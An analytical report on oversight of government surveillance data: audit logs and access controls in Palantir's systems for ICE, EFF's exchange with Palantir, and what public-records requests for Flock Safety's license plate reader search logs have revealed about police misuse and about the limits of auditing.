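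If ICE's 22,000 officers and agents each ran 10 searches a day, and a reviewer needed two minutes to check each search, checking all 220,000 would take about 920 full-time reviewers. Checking a random 1 percent would take about nine. Those reviewers would have a 1 percent chance of seeing any one improper search, and about a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one if an officer made 50.

Software could match the case number an officer enters against the cases assigned to that officer and send mismatches to a person for review. This works only if the agency requires case numbers. Palantir recommends that customers work out what normal use looks like for each group and set alerts for departures from it, such as large exports outside working hours. These alerts should catch one person's misuse more easily than misuse shared by a whole team.

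When a customer exports its organization's log, the copy usually omits actions taken by automated accounts, because those accounts belong to no organization. Reviewers who read the copy could therefore miss searches that a program ran every night.

### One search in four situations

An officer photographs the license plate of a woman who is lawfully filming an arrest from the sidewalk, then uses the platform to find out where she lives.

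An officer who looks up a woman's address out of curiosity acts alone and breaks his agency's rules. His role probably gives him access, since anyone who makes arrests needs to look up addresses. A marking would stop him only if her address were in protected data, such as another team's case. A checkpoint that requires a reason would make him invent one, which deters some people and gives investigators a false statement to confront him with. The log would list his name, the time and the record he opened. The controls suit this situation best, and they work well if somebody checks the log.

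Suppose a team looks up everyone who films it, although headquarters forbids this. The members all have access and all enter the same reason, perhaps "officer safety". If their own supervisor reviews these reasons, the review adds no further check. Alerts for unusual behavior may not trigger either, because the searches are normal for that team. Only a reviewer outside the unit is likely to object, and only if that reviewer knows the policy and wants it enforced.

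The Maine lawsuit shows how weak enforcement from headquarters can be. The Department of Homeland Security told the court that agents' threats to observers broke its policy, but it had emailed that policy to ICE's Boston office only hours earlier, according to Mother Jones (2026). A government lawyer also said that a review of federal records had found nothing on the two women who first sued, and that the government did not know what had happened to the photos agents took of them. If those photos never entered the platform, its audit log could not account for them.

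Software controls don't prevent a search that the agency's own policy permits. If an administrator adds "identifying people who interfere with operations" to the list of approved reasons, an officer can select that reason and obtain a woman's address while every control works as designed and the log entry is in order. Whether this is misuse or a lawful but contested practice depends on the courts. If her lawyers can obtain the log, it can still help her in court by showing how many people the agency searched for and under what heading.

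Suppose the woman's current address is only in a health file, which a marking has kept from immigration officers for years. A new government changes the policy and wants officers to see the file. Someone with the right permission removes the marking, which also lifts the restriction on tables built from that data. The marking protected her only while the people in charge of it wanted it to. ICE's 2013 promise about health coverage applications similarly ended when the government stopped supporting it.

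Retention limits work best in this last situation, because officials can quickly change permissions but cannot search records their predecessors deleted. They can still collect the data again or buy it from a broker, and deletion rules don't protect data the agency needs every day. Even so, retention limits are the only one of the six controls that can bind a future government that disagrees with them. Agencies should keep the audit log longer than the data, because a court may need it to learn what happened. The log also needs its own protection, since it can contain officers' search terms, including the names of people they looked up.

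### What happened with ELITE

ICE seems to have given ELITE to people before it knew whether it could trust them. ICE officials told Loftus that deportation officers get the app on their work phones, and that new hires could use it before their background checks were complete. All five officials, who work in different regions, said that officers without completed checks were still working in their areas, some nearly a year after ICE hired them. One recent recruit said that some colleagues "should've never been hired", let alone given access to ELITE. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior Homeland Security official, said this had never happened under previous administrations. Neither the department nor Palantir responded to Loftus.

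Software can easily cut off users who should no longer have access. ICM, the case system that Palantir built for ICE's investigators, suspended accounts when a background check expired or a user left the government. FALCON, Palantir's older search system for ICE, had "no automatic deprovisioning triggers", according to a 2020 email quoted by Biometric Update, so a former employee's account could stay open indefinitely. ICE officials acknowledged that this did not fully meet federal security standards. Palantir supplied both systems to ICE, so the technology does not explain the difference.

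The filters in ELITE are an even weaker limit. The leaked user guide gives operators instructions for turning them off for "Special Operations". *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026) quotes the guide's description of the people in these operations as groups "specifically targeted by Leadership for action". An officer who turns the filters off sees everyone on a list that ICE's leadership chose, rather than everyone in the system, but nothing in that step checks why a person is on the list. If ICE wanted to confine ELITE to people with removal orders, it could leave everyone else out of the data or restrict their records with a marking that officers in the field cannot remove.

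The government never published the privacy impact assessment that the law requires for ELITE, and Callahan said the app had skipped the usual process for preventing abuse. ELITE also avoided review under the government's risk-management rules for AI, because the department describes its output as "normalized address data" and classes it, like the tip system, as not high-impact. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues contrast this with the Oregon testimony, which describes a tool that helps decide where officers go. That seems to be a high-impact use.

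The safeguards for human review and the training that agents receive are not public. Just Futures Law has sued ICE for records about its Palantir tools, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*.

### Palantir's exchange with EFF

In January 2026, EFF wrote that reports about ELITE had confirmed its fears about combining government data. Palantir published a rebuttal, they talked on February 2, and EFF sent a list of questions. Palantir (2026) answered on March 6 in a letter from Courtney Bowman, who runs its privacy and civil liberties engineering. In a published reply, EFF accepted one correction, that Palantir had no contract with Customs and Border Protection, but found most of the letter unsatisfactory.

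**Separate systems and data-sharing agreements.** Palantir wrote that its customers' systems are separate and that departments share data only under agreements that comply with the law, including the Privacy Act. Departments with separate systems can still send each other files.

In January 2026, Medicaid officials gave ICE a dataset on millions of people, including people in the country legally, which a court order did not allow. ICE then sent it to Palantir in a Microsoft Teams chat, according to Michigan Public's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). In late May, Judge Chhabria paused the sharing of Medicaid data for immigration enforcement. In July, the government admitted that Medicaid officials had sent the same dataset again by mistake. ICE deleted that file, then found that half a dozen of its users still had copies from January. An ICE official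 cited "technological difficulties" and promised that the agency had found every version. Palantir told NPR that the dataset had been purged.

The two agencies were at fault for the original transfer, and it is unclear whether Palantir knew that the file broke the order. Still, Palantir's general assurance about agreements did not hold in this case. The platform's controls could not govern a file in a chat window, and even ICE could not be sure where the copies were.

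EFF also complained that Palantir had named no lawful basis for using Medicaid data. That criticism is too strong, because Chhabria's December ruling had already allowed ICE some of that data. EFF's better argument is that even with a legal basis, using the data in neighborhood sweeps may violate Palantir's own human rights policy, which treats the law as a minimum.

Palantir describes its role in ELITE as data integration. It later told Wired that it hosts ELITE but does not control or retain its data, according to *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show* (Knutson, 2026). Knutson reports that ICE had given the company voter data from at least six states. An internal ICE report from July listed the data as "pending Palantir entry" into ELITE. It is not known whether Palantir entered it.

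Both accounts can be true if Palantir's staff load whatever ICE supplies. But the company could then ask questions about the data when loading it. Voter rolls contain very few noncitizens, so the company ought to question a request to load them into a tool for finding deportable people.

Palantir says its platforms keep an "indelible audit log" of all activity from the moment data enters them. This is valuable, and many government systems keep worse records. "Indelible" overstates it slightly, because Palantir offers in its manual to help customers "eradicate" content that the law requires them to remove. That exception is sensible, since a log can itself contain private information, but it lets the customer and Palantir together erase part of the record.

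EFF objects that logs protect people only if someone uses them to detect harm and then changes access, design, support or contracts. It notes that authoritarian regimes have often kept detailed records of their abuses. The four situations support EFF's argument. Logs provide strong evidence against an officer who breaks the rules, but they protect people much less when the agency's own rules permit the harm. Palantir promises only that its software helps customers investigate misuse, and it has not given a public example of an ICE log leading to such a change.

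Palantir denied involvement in any database of protesters, and EFF replied that the denial avoided the question of what ICE can do with the tools it has. Knutson reports that later filings in the Maine case allege that ICE stored observers' photos and license plate numbers in ELITE itself. A lawyer representing protesters said this infringed First Amendment rights (Chen, 2026, *ICE is reportedly using a Palantir database to compile dossiers on protestors*). Even if the allegation is true, Palantir's denial may have been accurate, as with the observer records in ICM, so EFF's question about the tools was more useful.

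Palantir's critics tend to pass over its claim that the data it brings together shows whether a court has put someone's removal on hold, or whether their legal status prevents it. This information can prevent an unlawful arrest if the officer sees it in time. Whether ELITE shows it on the map or deeper in the file is not public.

EFF asked Palantir what reports of misuse it had received, what it had changed in response and how quickly. In its letter, Palantir acknowledged that misuse is always a risk and said it regularly turns down work, but it answered none of the three questions. It said its contracts and the needs of secure government customers limit how specific it can be.

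That is a fair reason to withhold details of an ICE investigation, but a poor one to withhold totals. Even NSO Group has published a count of the customers it disconnected. Palantir could publish how many reports of misuse it received in a year and how many led to a change in access or a contract, without naming a customer or a case.

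## What changes when outsiders can read the search logs?

Neither ICE nor Palantir has opened ELITE's search logs to the public. Flock Safety's license plate readers are a better test of outside scrutiny because thousands of local police agencies hold logs of searches on Flock's network, and state public records laws let anyone request a copy. Since 2025, reporters, campaigners and university researchers have read millions of entries.

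### How the network logs a search

Flock, founded in 2017, first sold its cameras to homeowners' associations. About 7,000 of the more than 17,000 American police agencies now use them, according to Security Management's *Clocking Flock*. The network has more than 120,000 cameras and records 20 billion plate scans a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). Software identifies each vehicle's plate, make, color and details such as a roof rack or bumper sticker, so an officer can search for a specific plate or just a red van. Officers can also search for vehicles that travel together.

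Each customer chooses who else may search its cameras: nobody, particular agencies, every agency in the state or within a set distance, or agencies nationwide. A single checkbox turns on nationwide sharing, which also lets a department search the cameras of other departments that share nationwide. Stores such as Home Depot and Lowe's can also share their camera data with police.

*Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), from the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, describes two monthly reports that Flock offers its customers. The Organization Audit lists searches by the customer's own officers, and the Network Audit lists searches of the customer's cameras by other agencies. Each entry gives the user, agency, time, plate, any case number, the reason the officer was required to enter, and how many networks and cameras the search covered. Neither report includes results, so a reader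 can see that a deputy looked for a plate on 6,000 networks, but not whether any camera had recorded the car or what the deputy did next.

Nationwide sharing also makes the network easier to inspect, because a search leaves an entry in the log of every network it reaches. *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026), from the campaign site DeFlock The USA, analyzes five months of the Network Audit that one rural county in North Carolina released. The log contained 6,389,309 searches by 4,129 agencies, including 327,222 by Houston police, more than 1,200 miles away. A single request to a small sheriff's office can reveal what thousands of other agencies searched for.

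The logs outsiders can read still have gaps. The first big disclosure, from the police department in Danville, Illinois, left out any search that did not include Danville's cameras, as The Barbed Wire's *Texas Police Are Running Constitutionally Questionable AI License Plate Searches for ICE* pointed out.

### What officers wrote in the reason field

In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported that the Danville log contained more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had run for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. ICE had no contract with Flock, but it could ask an officer with access to run a search.

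EFF used records requests to obtain records of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies logged between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected to protests. Nineteen agencies ran searches related to the "No Kings" demonstrations, and Tulsa police logged at least 38 protest-related searches. Officers often entered only the word "protest" as their reason for searching.

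Some of these searches had good grounds. An officer in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 searches after a tip about someone planning harm during the protests. In a more contested case, Border Patrol agents searched seven times for a driver who had shown them his middle finger and then allegedly pulled in front of one of their vehicles and slowed, forcing it to brake hard. Prosecutors charged him in federal court.

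EFF found hundreds of protest searches among the roughly 12 million it reviewed, or less than one in 10,000. But it could identify them only when officers entered a recognizable reason, and about 20 percent of the searches, some 2.4 million, had reasons as vague as "investigation" or "query". Its count is therefore a minimum, and the true number cannot be estimated from the log.

The log is stronger evidence when the misconduct is in the words police entered. EFF found that more than 80 agencies used stereotypes or slurs about Roma people in their searches, often without mentioning a crime. Police in Grand Prairie, Texas, entered a slur six times while using the feature that finds vehicles traveling together.

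In 2026 EFF examined more ordinary searches. School police in Buford, Georgia, whose district has about 6,000 students, ran more than 375 searches in 15 months to check whether families lived in the district. That was over half of all their searches, and some covered more than 5,800 networks. Officers at 26 agencies looked up vehicles over noise complaints, and several agencies ran searches related to job applications.

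An internal reviewer in Buford would have found nothing to report, because the district defends the practice. Outside readers can ask whether a tool that a town bought to catch car thieves should be used to track parents. This is function creep, and a review that only checks whether searches follow policy will miss it whenever the policy allows it.

The entries can also be misleading. Police in Davidson, North Carolina, logged a search as "Employment Background", but the chief told EFF that the investigator had chosen the words badly and was looking into a possible violation of a protective order. When EFF asked about 35 school-related searches, police in Delhi Township, Ohio, defended them and promised to document such searches differently. Clearer entries would help reviewers, but officers who know outsiders read the log also have a reason to write less revealing ones.

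### Three ways in for Border Patrol

The University of Washington researchers requested records from 48 agencies in their state and received them from 35. Washington law bars local police from using their resources for civil immigration enforcement. The researchers sorted the access they found by how it came about:

- **Front door:** at least eight agencies had shared their cameras directly with Border Patrol at some point in 2025.
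- **Back door:** Border Patrol searched the cameras of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorized it.
- **Side door:** local officers searched on behalf of federal agents. In May 2025, for example, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across 89 networks and gave the reason as "ICE".

Back-door access is the hardest to explain. Border Patrol may have had general access to the network, or the departments may have selected the nationwide option without realizing what it allowed. The researchers could not tell which, because the logs did not match the sharing settings. Renton police, for instance, listed 91 organizations that shared data with them, but their officers had searched up to 6,511 networks. The Organization Audit gives the number of networks searched but not their names. These records are hard to reconcile with Flock Safety's statement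 to California agencies that every instance of sharing is fully visible to them.

Sharing less reduced exposure. Olympia and Mount Vernon shared only with agencies in Washington, and their logs contain no searches by Border Patrol and none for immigration purposes. Lynnwood also shared only within the state. Its log contains no Border Patrol searches, but it does contain immigration-related searches by other police.

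### The search for a woman in Texas

On May 9, 2025, a user at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched Flock's network and wrote, "had an abortion, search for female." A second search reached 6,809 networks and 83,345 cameras, some of them in states where abortion is legal.

Relying on the sheriff's account, Flock Safety (2025) said reports that his office had targeted someone seeking reproductive care were false. The sheriff said the woman's family had reported that she took abortion medication and ran away, and that they feared she was hurt. Deputies used the widest search available to find her quickly, and she turned up safe in Dallas. Flock added that she was never criminally investigated or charged.

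Four months later, EFF obtained case records that answered the questions raised by the search log. They showed that deputies had opened a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus", logged evidence of the abortion and asked prosecutors about possible charges. Deputies may also have worried about her safety, but the records contradict the claim that there was no criminal investigation.

### Illinois and the federal pilots

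The Texas search also reached cameras in Illinois, where a 2023 law forbids sharing plate data to enforce abortion or immigration laws. Secretary of State Giannoulias began an audit. Flock reviewed its own records and cut off 47 agencies that had searched its cameras more than once for forbidden reasons after promising to obey the Illinois law.

In August 2025 a Colorado television station reported that Customs and Border Protection was searching Flock's network directly. Logs from three police departments showed that the agency regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. One department said it had not known it was sharing with the agency.

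Giannoulias announced that this access had broken Illinois law. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, published on August 25, Flock's chief executive, Langley (2025), admitted that some of the company's public statements had been inaccurate. Flock had run trials with Customs and Border Protection and with ICE's investigators, and had not created separate permissions for federal users. It paused the trials. *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* (Adams, 2025) reports that Flock denied breaking the law, which sets no specific penalty for violations.

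Flock lost some customers because of the publicity. A campaign group counted more than 50 agencies or local governments that canceled, suspended or rejected contracts or switched off cameras between January and mid-August 2026 (cited in Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Amid public backlash, surveillance tech company Flock announces platform changes*). That is under 1 percent of Flock's police customers, but the pace worried the company. Some cities that left have signed with a competitor, Axon, so their drivers are still on camera, and researchers will have to request Axon's logs instead.

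### What Flock's new controls can catch

In early August 2026 the Washington Post reported that at least 50 officers had been accused or convicted of misusing plate readers, often to follow wives and girlfriends. About a week later Flock announced that it would make some optional features mandatory for police by the end of the year. About a third of its police customers had turned on Audit Assistance, which flags unusual searches. Langley said he had hoped local lawmakers would require such features.

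| Change | What it can stop or expose | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Search-term filter for Illinois data, June 2025 | An officer who writes a forbidden reason | An officer who writes "investigation" |
| Separate category for federal users, August 2025 | Federal accounts in statewide and nationwide searches | Local officers who search for federal agents or lend them a login |
| Audit Assistance with automatic lockout | Repeated searches for one plate, or bursts of searches at night | A few searches at ordinary hours, or a habit the whole department shares |
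| Required case codes | Searches with no case behind them | A real case number attached to an unrelated plate, unless someone compares the two |
| Filter by type of offense | Outside searches labeled as immigration enforcement | The same search under another label |
| Seven-day default for keeping data | Searches into a driver's older movements | An officer who searches every week |

Flock's filters depend on officers labeling their searches honestly. When Flock blocked certain terms, officers found that the system accepted "investigation" and "hehehe", according to the ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock’s Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026). Flock then replaced the text box with a menu, which the ACLU says gave officers a list of acceptable answers.

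Case codes are more promising than the ACLU suggests. A made-up reason such as "investigation" can't be disproved from the log, but a supervisor can check whether a case number relates to the car that was searched for. Case codes therefore help only if supervisors check them.

The shorter storage period does not apply to every customer. According to Langley (2026) in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, existing customers keep their current periods, and agencies can store data for up to a year with approval from an elected official or governing body. In September, businesses that share cameras with police were still waiting for the offense filter (Flock Safety, *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers*, 2026).

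Savannah, Georgia, fired six police employees in August 2026 after Audit Assistance drew attention to their searches. DeFlock The USA reports that in one of these cases, a federal immigration agent used the account of his wife, a police officer, to run nearly 1,000 plate searches covering six states. *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras* (Kantra, 2026) reports that in the same week, the sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited the tool with exposing three deputies.

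These cases show that the tool can catch misuse, but not how often it does. As the ACLU notes, nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the tool could be catching 95 percent of them or 5 percent. Flock keeps the detection criteria secret so that officers cannot evade them, but it could still let an independent tester add staged improper searches to the log and publish the share the tool flagged.

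### Why a small sample misses most misuse

Suppose a department reviews a random 1 percent of its searches, and the reviewer recognizes only one improper search in five because the others have believable reasons. The chance of catching any one improper search is 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2 percent. An officer who makes five improper searches has about a 1 percent chance of getting caught (1 − 0.998⁵).

| Improper searches by one officer | Chance of discovery if the department reviews 1 percent | Chance if it reviews everything |
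|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 67% |
| 124 | 22% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 86% | Nearly 100% |

The second row matches the case of a former Milwaukee officer who looked up his romantic partner 124 times, according to court documents cited in Duffy's *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*. The third row is roughly the number of searches made with the Savannah officer's account. Random sampling eventually finds obsessive users, but by then they have been following someone for months. The table also assumes that the reviewer's chance of noticing each search is independent of the others. If an officer gives the same believable reason every time, the reviewer may miss them all.

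If the reviewer were trained to recognize four out of five improper searches, the chance of catching the officer with five searches would rise only to 4 percent. Reviewing more searches helps far more, and the workload is manageable for most departments. The agencies in EFF's data averaged about 300 searches a month each, which a supervisor could check in about 10 hours at two minutes per search. Houston, which ran at least 65,000 a month, would need about 14 full-time reviewers.

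Police in Kalamazoo, Michigan, use software to flag license plate searches for review. They checked every search flagged in October 2026, found all of them within policy and reported this to a citizens' board, according to Public Media Network's *KDPS Reports on October License Plate Reader Audit to Citizens Review Board* (2026). Officers may have behaved well, or the software may have flagged the wrong searches. The board could tell the difference if it also received a random sample of unflagged searches.

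### Searches from elsewhere, and alerts without a search

A department that reviews only its own officers' searches covers a small part of what happens to its residents' data. Bluffton, South Carolina, has civilians audit its searches every quarter, but DeFlock The USA objects that they review only what Bluffton's officers do. The Network Audit would also show them searches by outside agencies. However, if Bluffton's log resembled the North Carolina county's, it would have about 1.3 million entries a month, and checking each for two minutes would take about 270 full-time reviewers. Those reviewers still couldn't open a Houston case file to check whether the reason given for a search was true.

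Reviewers can spot some problems in a search log without reading every entry. In Mountain View, California, a statewide search setting was on for 29 of the city's 30 cameras, and more than 250 agencies ran about 600,000 searches without the city's authorization over more than a year. Anyone who listed the agencies in the log would have discovered the unauthorized searches in minutes, but nobody was reviewing it, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026). When the police chief found out, he shut down all 30 cameras, and the city council ended the contract.

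Alerts from immigration hotlists don't appear in the search logs. Flock's cameras can compare each passing plate with lists from the FBI's national crime database. Only ICE adds entries to the list called "Immigration Violator", which includes people named in warrants that ICE issues without a judge. If a local agency has selected that list, its officers receive an alert when a listed car passes. ICE doesn't receive the alert, though the officers may call ICE or stop the car themselves.

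Hotlist alerts don't require anyone to run a search, so they would not appear in a report of searches, and a rule requiring a case code for each search would not cover them. EFF had to ask agencies for their hotlist settings. Police in Sparks, Nevada, list immigration enforcement as a prohibited use on their public page, but the records show that they used the ICE list. They could resolve the contradiction by unticking a box, but they could also tick it again later.

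### Agencies that refused

Outsiders can read these logs only if an agency releases them, and several agencies in Washington did not release theirs. Sedro-Woolley replied that no records existed because it had never run either report in Flock. Arlington, Everett, Kent, Medina and Tukwila refused to release their Network Audits, arguing that reports their staff had not reviewed were not public records. The university researchers are appealing.

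If that argument succeeds, a police department could keep its log secret by never reading it. Departments with the least internal oversight would also have the least outside oversight. Abington, Massachusetts, and Akron, Ohio, similarly refused EFF's requests for hotlist settings.

A better reason for caution is that a full log contains the plates police searched for, and publishing them could warn a suspect or reveal that someone had reported a violent partner. But an agency can remove the plate numbers and still release the user's agency, the time, the reason and the number of networks searched. EFF needed only those fields for its findings about protests and slurs. To trace an officer who keeps looking up one car, readers would also need a code in place of each plate, which would show repeated searches without revealing whose car it was.

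### The case that the cameras solve crimes

Alongside the misuse, police have had real successes with the cameras. Langley says that Flock's technology helps officers solve more than one million crimes a year, and that in July 2026 alone it detected over 1,000 missing people and 20,000 stolen cars. Police used the cameras to search for a suspect in a fatal shooting at Brown University and to find a former officer who had allegedly threatened a mass shooting at a Louisiana festival. Bluffton's police say about 50 readers have helped resolve 52 incidents since 2024, 38 of them by arrest.

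These figures count cases in which a camera helped, and some of those cases would have ended the same way without one. The University of Washington researchers cite three studies that dispute how effective plate readers are and an analysis by Flock representatives that finds them very effective. The search logs can't resolve this disagreement because they don't record the results of searches. If officers had to record whether each search produced a useful lead, the logs could provide evidence of both benefit and abuse.

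The logs have already provided some evidence about how long the data remains useful. Langley wrote that over 90 percent of searches without a full plate take place within a week of the event, which is why Flock now recommends keeping data for seven days. A town that stores everyone's movements for a year therefore greatly reduces privacy to support a small share of these searches.

### Who can audit whom

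Several kinds of people can examine how police use the network, and their powers differ.

| Reviewer | Who can start a review | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The police chief or the agency's Flock administrator | Its officers' searches and case files, and outside searches of its cameras | Discipline, referral to prosecutors, an end to sharing |
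| Vendor | Flock | Every customer's searches, but not their case files | Lockouts for users or agencies |
| State official | The official, if state law gives the office a role | In Illinois, how outside agencies used the state's camera data | In Illinois, no specific penalty |
| Inspector general | The office itself | Internal records and staff of the government it oversees | Usually only recommendations |
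| Court | A prosecutor, or a person with grounds to sue | Evidence that the parties obtain | Convictions, damages and orders |
| Public | Anyone who files a records request | Whatever the agency releases, without results | Nothing directly |

The customer has the best information but sometimes also a serious conflict of interest, because in some towns the Flock administrator is the police chief. Marci Bakely, an Air Force veteran in Georgia, found that her former boyfriend, a police chief, had searched for her plate hundreds of times. Prosecutors charged him with stalking and misusing a plate reader. An automatic lockout that waits for the administrator's approval would do little where the chief approves his own searches. Auditing also varies between agencies. KSL, a Utah broadcaster, surveyed more than 30 of the state's police agencies and found large differences in how they audit plate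 searches.

Flock can see patterns across all its customers, which no single town can. It used that view to cut off the 47 agencies, but only after the Danville log had embarrassed it. Its contracts also limit what a city can do to Flock. The terms offered to Berkeley, California, capped the company's liability at one year's fees, roughly $65,000 to $80,000 per program, and did not let the city end the contract without cause.

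State officials can act for everyone in the state, but the law available to the Illinois official set no specific penalty. California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon in October 2025 for sharing license plate data with federal agencies. Inspectors general can see far more than the public can, as the Los Angeles review of LASER showed, but they usually depend on the agency to act on their findings. In October 2026, Homeland Security's inspector general was still waiting for ICE to carry out the office's 2022 recommendations on visa files.

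The public has the weakest formal powers but has brought about the most visible changes so far. Campaigners who requested one town's log set off the Illinois audit, and reporters' requests exposed the reach of the federal trials. Techdirt reports that the city council of Redmond, Washington, voted unanimously to switch off its cameras after learning that Border Patrol had searched those in nearby Auburn. Public pressure works on a council that can cancel a contract before the next election, but it has much less effect on an agency such as ICE, whose budget no town controls.

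Lawsuits can reveal how audits work in practice even when the plaintiffs lose. Two residents sued Norfolk over its cameras and lost, but the Institute for Justice (2026), the law firm that represented them, says the case showed that the people responsible for auditing Norfolk's searches were too short-staffed to review them effectively. Wheeler, a crime analyst who works with police departments, served as the plaintiffs' expert witness (Wheeler, 2026, *License Plate Reader Searches Should Require a Warrant*).
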